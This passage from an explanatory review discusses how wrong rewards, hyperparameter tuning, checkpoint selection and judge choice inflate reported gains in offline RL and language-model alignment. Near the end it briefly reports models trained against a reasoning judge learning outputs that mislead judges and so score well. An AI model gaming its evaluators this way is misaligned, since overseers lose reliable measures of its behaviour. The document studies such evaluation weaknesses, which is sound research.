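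where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong, and the indicator **1** equals 1 whenever the policy leaves the data. The proof relies on the fact that such a learner has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards, whatever it assigns to unrecorded actions. One of those functions gives a huge penalty for leaving the data, and the only way to do well under it is to stay inside.

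The second part is the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the constraint alone produces a good policy and the reward hardly matters. This is true of recordings from an optimal policy, where staying within the data means copying that policy. It can also be true of mediocre recordings if the bad ones end early.

Suppose, for example, that a hopping robot's dataset contains two actions. A steady hop earns 1 and keeps the robot upright. A lunge also earns 1 but tips the robot over, and the dataset contains nothing after a lunge. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the learner assign −20 to anything unknown, which is twice the worst possible total when rewards lie between −1 and 1. With the true reward, hopping forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and lunging is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.

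| Reward in the dataset | Hop forever | Lunge | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | −17 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| Negated | −10 | −19 | 0 |

If the data contain only hops and lunges, the robot hops under all three rewards, even the one that punishes every hop, because it rates outcomes missing from the data as worse. An online learner with the negated reward would lunge immediately, since falling ends the episode with a penalty of 1 while hopping brings a penalty of 10. Cloning also does badly. If half the recorded actions are lunges, a cloned robot falls after two actions on average.

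If the dataset also includes recordings of the robot standing still, which earns nothing, the reward matters because the data now show two ways to survive. The true reward still favours hopping, the zero reward doesn't distinguish hopping from standing, and the negated reward favours standing. More varied data can therefore make a policy worse when the reward is poor, although researchers usually regard variety as an advantage.

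The example also works only if the dataset omits the fall. If the dataset included the fall and marked the episode as finished, the learner would count no reward after it. With the negated reward, it would then choose the lunge, at −1, over hopping, at −10. Li and colleagues removed the falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets in their wrong-reward experiments for this reason, and because D4RL's entries for those steps lack a valid next state.

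### What wrong rewards achieved

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and negated true rewards. The table shows normalised scores, averaged over ten seeds, for the explicitly pessimistic algorithm ATAC. Among the value estimates that fit the data, ATAC searches for one that gives the policy a low value relative to the recorded behaviour.

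| Dataset | Cloning | True | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
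| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. Longer episodes in that dataset have higher returns, so a policy that avoids falling almost automatically scores well. The medium-replay data come from many stages of an online learner's training and include more ways to survive. On those data, the true reward beats the wrong ones by at least 24 points. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length gives no information about return. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, wrong rewards do worse than behavior cloning.

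Li and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much a dataset helps. They divide the best possible return by the amount by which the worst policy trained on a wrong reward falls short of it. If the best score is 100, the measure is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or 11.8, for the medium Hopper dataset and 1.9 for the medium-replay dataset. It depends on the learning algorithm as well as the dataset.

On the random Hopper data, the negated reward scores 25 points higher than the true reward, but the column with the falls removed shows that 13 of those points come from editing the dataset. The policy trained on the negated reward also hardly moves forward. It stays up for 959 steps on average and earns 1 for each, about 30% of the roughly 3,200 an expert earns, so staying up accounts for nearly all of its score of 30.5.

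On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scores 81.4 with the true reward, 2.1 when the falls are removed but the true reward is kept, and 2.0 when the rewards are also set to zero. Removing the falls accounts for almost all of the drop, so the drop is not evidence that CQL is extremely sensitive to the reward.

Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, trying up to four settings with two seeds and keeping the one with the best true score. They therefore used the true reward to select their zero-reward policies, though not to train them. For ATAC on the medium Hopper data, they chose a coefficient of 100 with zero rewards and 1 with negated ones. A user with no reward at all would not know which to pick. The experiments show that training on a wrong reward can produce a good policy, but such a user might get a considerably worse one.

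They did retrain the winners with ten new seeds, which was necessary because scores from tuning could be much too high. With random rewards on the medium-expert Hopper data, another pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 after retraining.

The survival instinct also has limits as a safety measure. Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe steps from 16 datasets of simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest. The policies met the safety limit on nine of the 16 tasks, but exceeded it by a factor of about three to six on the four tasks in which a robot moves in circles. If the data favour the wrong behaviour, relabelling them with a better reward may not correct the policy.

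### Screening the datasets

If an algorithm can learn a good policy from a dataset with any reward, that dataset can't be used to tell which preference method learns the best reward. For this reason, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and screened them with zero, random and negated rewards. Most of the tasks are simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The main datasets contain everything an online learner recorded until it succeeded about half the time.

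Li and colleagues had also used Meta-World, but with noisy demonstrations from a scripted controller. They ended each episode when the arm succeeded, which marks the successful demonstrations even if the reward is wrong. Both studies ran IQL on the two tasks they have in common, and the table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Task | Data | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
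| Open a drawer | Scripted, Li | 93 | 84 | 52 |
| Open a drawer | Online learner, Choi | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| Close a box | Scripted, Li | 58 | 54 | 23 |
| Close a box | Online learner, Choi | 93 | 1 | 0 |

The studies also differ in tuning and in how they test the policies, so the recordings may not explain the whole difference. But a task's name is clearly a poor guide to whether the task needs a good reward. Researchers have to screen the actual dataset, preferably with the algorithm they will use on it.

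Choi and colleagues then compared their own method, LiRE, with earlier ones. Most methods collect answers about unrelated pairs of segments. LiRE inserts each new segment into a ranked list by comparing it with the middle segment, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A ranked list of 20 segments gives an answer for all 190 pairs, but building it takes far fewer questions. In the experiments, each answer yielded about 11 training pairs.

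The next table shows success rates averaged over the eight main tasks, with 500 comparisons and six seeds. The scores come from the last five policies of each run, so nobody picked the best checkpoint.

| Reward or method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| True reward | 86.1 |
| LiRE | 74.8 |
| SeqRank, which builds short ranked lists | 50.3 |
| OPRL | 42.5 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 |
| Plain reward network | 40.4 |
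| IPL, without a reward network | 23.8 |
| DPPO, without a reward network | 15.2 |
| Zero reward | 10.3 |
| Random reward | 9.4 |
| Negated reward | 0.3 |

Preference Transformer uses a more complex network that can take earlier steps in a segment into account. In these reruns it barely improved on the plain network on average, and with 1,000 comparisons it scored lower, at 38.7 against the plain network's 43.8. The reruns are a useful outside test of the older methods, but the team that ran them had a competing method, and the older methods might do better with settings tuned for the new datasets.

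The zero-reward scores also help interpret results on individual tasks. The plain network succeeds 24.8% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, while a zero reward achieves 24.7%. On two button-pressing tasks, the plain network scores slightly below the zero reward. The 500 comparisons therefore produced no meaningful improvement over a zero reward on three of the eight tasks.

### How long to train the reward network

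Part of LiRE's lead depends on how long the reward network is trained. Choi and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs, or passes through the preference data, in their main comparison. They also tried 5,000 epochs for the plain network and two versions of LiRE. One version uses the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The other, shown in the table above, drops the exponentials and sets the probability of preferring the first segment to *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

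Dropping the exponentials widens the gaps between high totals. Segments with learned totals of 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula would need totals of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 to give the same probabilities under the new one. This separates the best behaviour more clearly from the merely good, which should help the policy find it.

| Method | 300 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, usual formula | 40.4 | 56.7 |
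| LiRE, usual formula | 45.9 | 74.6 |
| LiRE, without exponentials | 74.8 | 81.0 |

At 300 epochs, the new formula seems to add 29 points and the ranked lists only 5. At 5,000 epochs, the formula adds about 6 and the lists 18. The three versions rank in the same order both times, but the main explanation for LiRE's success shifts from the formula to the lists. The 81.0 figure may be off by a few points, because two of the eight tasks have exactly the same mean and standard deviation, which suggests a copying error.

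A second inconsistency is in the results for OPRL, a baseline. In the main comparison, OPRL succeeds at pulling a lever 54.7% of the time. In a later comparison of the two formulas, OPRL with the usual formula scores 96.0% on that task, although its scores on the other three tasks match the main results exactly. Either one figure is wrong or the setup changed. A researcher who copied the baseline from this paper could be off by 41 points, depending on which table they used.

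Choi and colleagues also tested LiRE on a new button-pressing dataset, using 200 answers from one of the paper's authors. LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time, while the plain network with the usual formula succeeded 38.0% of the time. This suggests that the ranked lists work without the perfectly consistent answers a program gives, though one person who knows the method isn't a typical user.

### Why accurate preferences may not give good policies

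A user who can't run policies could hold back some of the comparisons and check how well the reward network predicts them. This validation set requires neither the environment nor the true reward. It would solve much of the tuning problem if better predictions led to better policies.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward networks with five methods on 12 D4RL tasks, using 60 comparisons per task. The methods differed markedly in the likelihood their networks gave to held-out answers. Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards using IQL, with five seeds and the same settings on every task. All the methods gave similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward.

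One possible reason for the weak link between prediction scores and policy performance is that the scores count all comparisons, while a policy depends mostly on which behaviour the network ranks highest. Suppose four behaviours have true returns of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A network that swaps the best two gets five of the six pairs right, but the policy chooses the behaviour worth 30. A network that reverses the order of the worst three gets only three pairs right, yet the policy chooses the behaviour worth 40. Zhou and Biyik describe the weak link between reward learning and policy performance as a known problem in both robot control and language models, citing work by Tien and colleagues among others.

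The other possible reason is that the datasets don't need an accurate reward. Zhou and Biyik recognise this and plot two reference scores for each task, one from the true reward and one from zero rewards. On most tasks, the true reward gives the highest score and zero rewards the lowest, so the reward does make some difference. But the average over 12 tasks can't show whether the five networks were all good enough or whether their differences were hidden by tasks where the reference scores are close. Telling these apart would require comparing the networks only on tasks where the reference scores are far apart.

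## What this means for reported gains in language-model alignment

Developers align a language model by training it to give the kind of responses people prefer. They often train it on a fixed set of comparisons between responses, which makes alignment a form of offline preference-based RL.

| Offline RL | Language-model alignment |
|---|---|
| State and action | Prompt and response |
| Dataset | Fixed pairs of responses, one marked as preferred |
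| Policy | The language model in training |
| Regularisation coefficient | Strength of the pull towards the starting model |
| Test environment | A benchmark, or a judge that compares responses |

The judge that rates a model's answers is usually another language model. A researcher who tries sixteen settings and reports the one the judge rates highest is doing what an offline RL researcher does when tuning in the simulator. However, a developer can have the model answer any prompt at any time, so the main unknown is how highly people would rate the answer.

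### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from a model that has already learned from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

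Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β times a log-ratio in place of a learned reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) justifies this substitution by showing that if a model maximises a reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model, the reward must equal β times that log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and DPO needs no separate reward network.

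β is the regularisation coefficient. Suppose training has to give the preferred response an 80% chance of winning. At β = 1, the model has to make it four times as likely relative to the rejected response as it was at the start. At β = 0.1 the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a small β lets the model move much further from where it began. (A response's probability is a product over perhaps hundreds of words, which makes a factor of a million less extreme than it sounds.)

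Developers also tune the learning rate and training length, and choose which checkpoint to keep. Some DPO variants add more hyperparameters. Testing has its own settings, such as the prompt format and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.

### How much tuning can change

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on grids of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model wins 84.5% of comparisons. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model weaker than before DPO. A well-tuned new method could therefore beat a badly tuned old one by more than the entire gain from alignment training. Each setting had only one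 training seed, so some of the 295-point difference may be due to chance.

As in other preference-based RL, a developer can hold back some of the preference pairs for validation, but the loss on them was a poor guide to which setting was best. On eleven benchmarks, the setting with the lowest validation loss fell, on average, 53% of the way from the best setting to the worst. For the smallest model, it was the worst setting for chat quality. One problem is that β changes the scale of the loss, but the loss was unreliable even among settings with the same β. Similarly, Zhou and Biyik found in robot control that better preference predictions didn't lead to better policies. Because the validation loss is unreliable, developers have a good reason to tune on the benchmark itself.

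Reusing settings from another dataset or model is also risky. For the two largest models, the best of nine shared settings on one preference dataset was the worst on another. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was also the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. A researcher who runs DPO as a baseline with a published β may therefore unintentionally make DPO look much weaker than it is.

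The best setting also depends on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ scored best on the chat benchmarks, while one five times as high scored best on tests with fixed answers. Two judges from different companies mostly agreed on the ranking of the settings, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 for all but the smallest model.

### Eight methods with the same search

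Many papers propose a replacement for DPO and report that it does better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives, using the same hyperparameter search for each, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred the SFT model's summaries in 35.6% of comparisons. After alignment, the figure was 91.2% for DPO and between 87.2% and 92.6% for the alternatives. With 500 comparisons per method, each method's figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences between methods could be noise. The gain of more than 50 points over the SFT model is far too large to be noise.

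The same study shows that a method's training recipe can make it look worse than it is. ORPO, one of the alternatives, originally combined SFT and alignment in a single stage. In that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares responses, while DPO scored 23.4%. With a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 24.1%. ASFT, another single-stage method, originally had no β. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate on the summaries by 43.4 points.

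One difference between methods did survive equal tuning in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight. DPO, ORPO and two others are called pairwise because their loss depends on the gap between the two responses in a pair. The other four are pointwise, which means they raise the likelihood of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods did better on every measure. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight methods, none would have separated them more clearly (*p* = 1/70, or 0.014). The pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but results were mixed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. These are each method's best scores, found by tuning on the same benchmarks the paper reports. But on AlpacaEval 2, the 8-billion result also held when the team averaged each method's three best settings, so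 one lucky configuration can't explain it.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that four variants had no consistent advantage over DPO in a preliminary comparison on writing Amazon reviews.

### Checkpoints and repeated tests

A paper that reports the best checkpoint on its test questions can show a gain that disappears on new ones, even though the developer can release that checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found that the best and worst checkpoints within a typical training run differed by 3.5 percentage points in test accuracy. Yet over 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation questions gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by validation loss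 did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last. Much of the difference between checkpoints was therefore no use to someone choosing among them with a few hundred questions.

Small benchmarks make the problem worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine small mathematical reasoning models 20 times each. The 2024 AIME, a school competition commonly used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Across three benchmarks, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was 5 to 15 points. The seed here changed only which words a trained model sampled, and training the model again would add further variation.

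Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models, using ten seeds on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and tuning temperature and similar settings for each model. The models' developers use RL methods similar to those used in alignment and report results in the same way, although mathematics isn't alignment in the usual sense. The table shows the gain from RL over the starting model, in percentage points.

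| Starting model | RL method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

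The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks vanished. The 2025 exam works as a held-out test because most of these models' developers measured their progress on the 2024 exam. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained nothing on the 2025 exam. This suggests that they had been fitted to the 2024 exam, although the 2025 exam is also harder for these models, so a small improvement is less likely to show. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept their gains on both exams.

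The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Oat-Zero scores 79.4% on MATH-500, far above its starting model's 64.3%, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scores 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero beats its instruction-tuned counterpart, 83.9% to 77.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models also held up well, including on the 2025 exam.

### Random rewards

Li and colleagues showed in their work on the survival instinct that a robot can learn to walk from recordings labeled with the wrong reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models, though the mechanism differs because these models generate new answers during training. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and trained it with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those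 with higher rewards.

| Reward for an answer | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| It is correct | +29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | +13.8 |

If random rewards raise a model's score by 21 points, a 25-point gain from a new reward is weak evidence that the new reward works. The gains from spurious rewards occurred mostly in Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse, so testing a second model family would have exposed the problem.

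Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. In the revised version of the paper, they explain the increase by GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change a probability. The rule tends to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to do, even when the rewards carry no information.

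The habit can't fully explain the gain, though. The coin toss raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would have brought the score to only 57.6%, and even 100% code would have brought it to only 60.9%.

A weak baseline may account for much of the rest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the seven widely shared RL papers they examined, including this one, reported much lower scores for the starting model than standard evaluations do. Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu, measured the same starting model at 64.3%. Against that baseline, the coin-toss reward yields a gain of 6.5 points and the correct reward 14.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original work, reports that simply replacing Qwen's default prompt with an irrelevant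 one improved the model's score by 19.4%. A researcher who tunes the trained model's behaviour through RL but leaves the baseline's prompt alone has tuned only one side of the comparison.

Others suspect that the model had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) connects the gains to memorised answers. The second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also count any real learning as leakage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports using training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Shao and colleagues' own results on newer questions are consistent with contamination. On AIME 2024, the coin-toss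 reward raised the score by 10.2 points and the correct reward raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the correct reward was clearly ahead.

### Why language models are easier to test

These results show that the habits of offline RL research carry over to language-model alignment, where they are easier to justify. Unlike a hospital, a language-model developer can test every candidate model on thousands of prompts before any user sees it. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, this is selection before deployment, and using a judge to choose β is a legitimate part of it, as long as the final score comes from new prompts.

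Testing a language model also takes a fairly modest amount of compute and puts no patient at risk. Mahadik and colleagues spent 8,454 GPU-hours on training and 3,395 on evaluation, which covered eleven benchmarks, two judges and many intermediate checkpoints. Published settings may be useless to a developer with new data, but that developer can search again.

So the objection that users couldn't repeat the hyperparameter search mostly doesn't apply here. The remaining problems are that some methods are tuned more than others, the reported scores come from the same questions used to choose the hyperparameters, and the judge may not measure what people want.

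### A thousand prompts to choose, a thousand to score

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, handles the second of these problems well but leaves the third open. It tests a way to train a language model with fewer human choices between responses. The baseline collects all the choices before training, using responses from the starting model. The new algorithm updates the model as choices arrive and selects the pairs of responses whose outcome is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the baseline trained on 200,000.

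A simulator, rather than people, made these choices. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human choices. It gave each response a reward, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability of choosing one over the other. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for training, another 1,000 for choosing hyperparameters and a further 1,000 for the final score. That score is the average probability that the simulator chooses the trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's response over the starting model's.

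Selecting a checkpoint on 1,000 prompts and scoring it on another 1,000 protects against luck with particular prompts. The baseline saves a checkpoint every 160 batches of 64 prompts, or about 20 over a full run. It keeps the one with the highest win rate on the selection prompts. A win rate over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. If the 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the selected checkpoint's measured win rate would be up to 3 points too high. The errors aren't independent, so the real bias is probably much smaller. Scoring the selected checkpoint on the other 1,000 prompts removes this bias, whatever its size.

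The split can't protect against errors in the simulator, because the same simulator provides the training labels, the selection scores and the final scores. Suppose the simulator gives longer responses one extra point of reward, while people don't care about length. A model that learned only to write longer responses would win 73% of comparisons judged by the simulator and 50% of those judged by people. Its simulator score would be 73% on the selection prompts, the final prompts and any others from the same source. The split also doesn't test unfamiliar kinds of request, because all the prompts come from one internal collection.

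Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the model it trains, which makes its choices complex enough. That is a fair reason to expect the new algorithm to learn real preferences quickly too. But an algorithm that learns a judge's preferences faster may also learn the judge's mistakes faster. The study could have checked directly by having people compare responses on the last 1,000 prompts.

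The count of choices on the horizontal axis also leaves out the comparisons used to test checkpoints. Testing 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 comparisons, as many as the new algorithm's entire budget in the headline result. This omission favours the baseline, so it doesn't explain the new algorithm's lead. But Asghari and colleagues developed all the algorithms by trial and error, and readers can't tell how much of that effort went into each.

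The tenfold saving was measured. The paper's thousandfold figure comes from extending the fitted curves until the baseline has a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as it received in the experiment.

### Holding out the judge

Using a different judge for the final score would catch some of the errors that new prompts miss, but only those the two judges don't share. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o and another on responses from Gemini 1.5. When both large models judged the two copies, each tended to favour the copy trained on its own responses. It gave that copy a win rate averaging 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates for it, equivalent to one judge giving a copy 62% and the other giving it 38%. When the large models only labelled pairs for DPO, the excess was 5.2%. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3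 as the two judges, it was close to zero, so a shared source doesn't always produce a bias.

The bias also extends to related models. When the judge was a different model from the same series as the one that wrote the training data, the excess was 8.9%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, sensibly reserves GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation, but one of its two training judges is the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so the evaluation may not be fully separate from the training.

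Even unrelated judges can share weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a reasoning judge got high scores by learning to produce outputs that mislead judges. Those outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark not used in the training.

Several recent gains have nevertheless held up when a different judge scored the results. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with any of three judges improved the model substantially, according to a separate evaluation judge. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), the new method still had the highest average after DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, with 55.1 compared with 54.2 for the best rival and 52.1 for the starting model. The improvement over the starting model is fairly clear, but the lead over the rival is small and could easily depend on tuning.

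*Autorubric* (2026) used one judge for both the reward and the evaluation, and reports that the gain shrank under an independent judge. The independent judge gave the trained model the same average score as the first judge had, 0.795, but gave the starting model a higher score than the first judge had, 0.772. The trained model still scored higher than the starting model, although the test used newly generated responses to only 81 prompts, which had also been used for validation.

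Human raters are still the most convincing outside judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models each preferred the trained model in 57% to 62% of comparisons. The majority of human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The study was small and the raters weren't experts, but a ratio of almost six to one is unlikely to reflect a quirk of the automatic judges.

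### Situations that developers can't sample

All these checks assume that the developer can collect prompts like the ones users will send. That assumption is reasonable for helpfulness or writing style but weaker for rare failures. If a model behaves badly in none of 1,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures. More tests can lower this limit, as long as the test conversations resemble the real ones.

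The alignment claims most similar to the offline case are about how a model will behave in situations that nobody can sample beforehand. A developer may want to know what a model will do when it controls equipment that isn't yet connected, or once other systems have adapted to its presence. The developer can only build a stand-in for that situation, much as a hospital can only build a model of its patients. The training settings that perform best in the stand-in may do so because of its errors, and held-out prompts from the same stand-in contain the same errors.

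*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared 11 models in three environments, with language models providing both the rewards and the evaluation scores. The evaluation judge was sound by the usual standard, since its ranking of 150 responses agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But whether earlier safety training reduced or increased harmful behaviour depended on the design of the environment. A developer who tested in only one environment could have been wrong about the direction of the effect in another, even with an accurate judge and new prompts.
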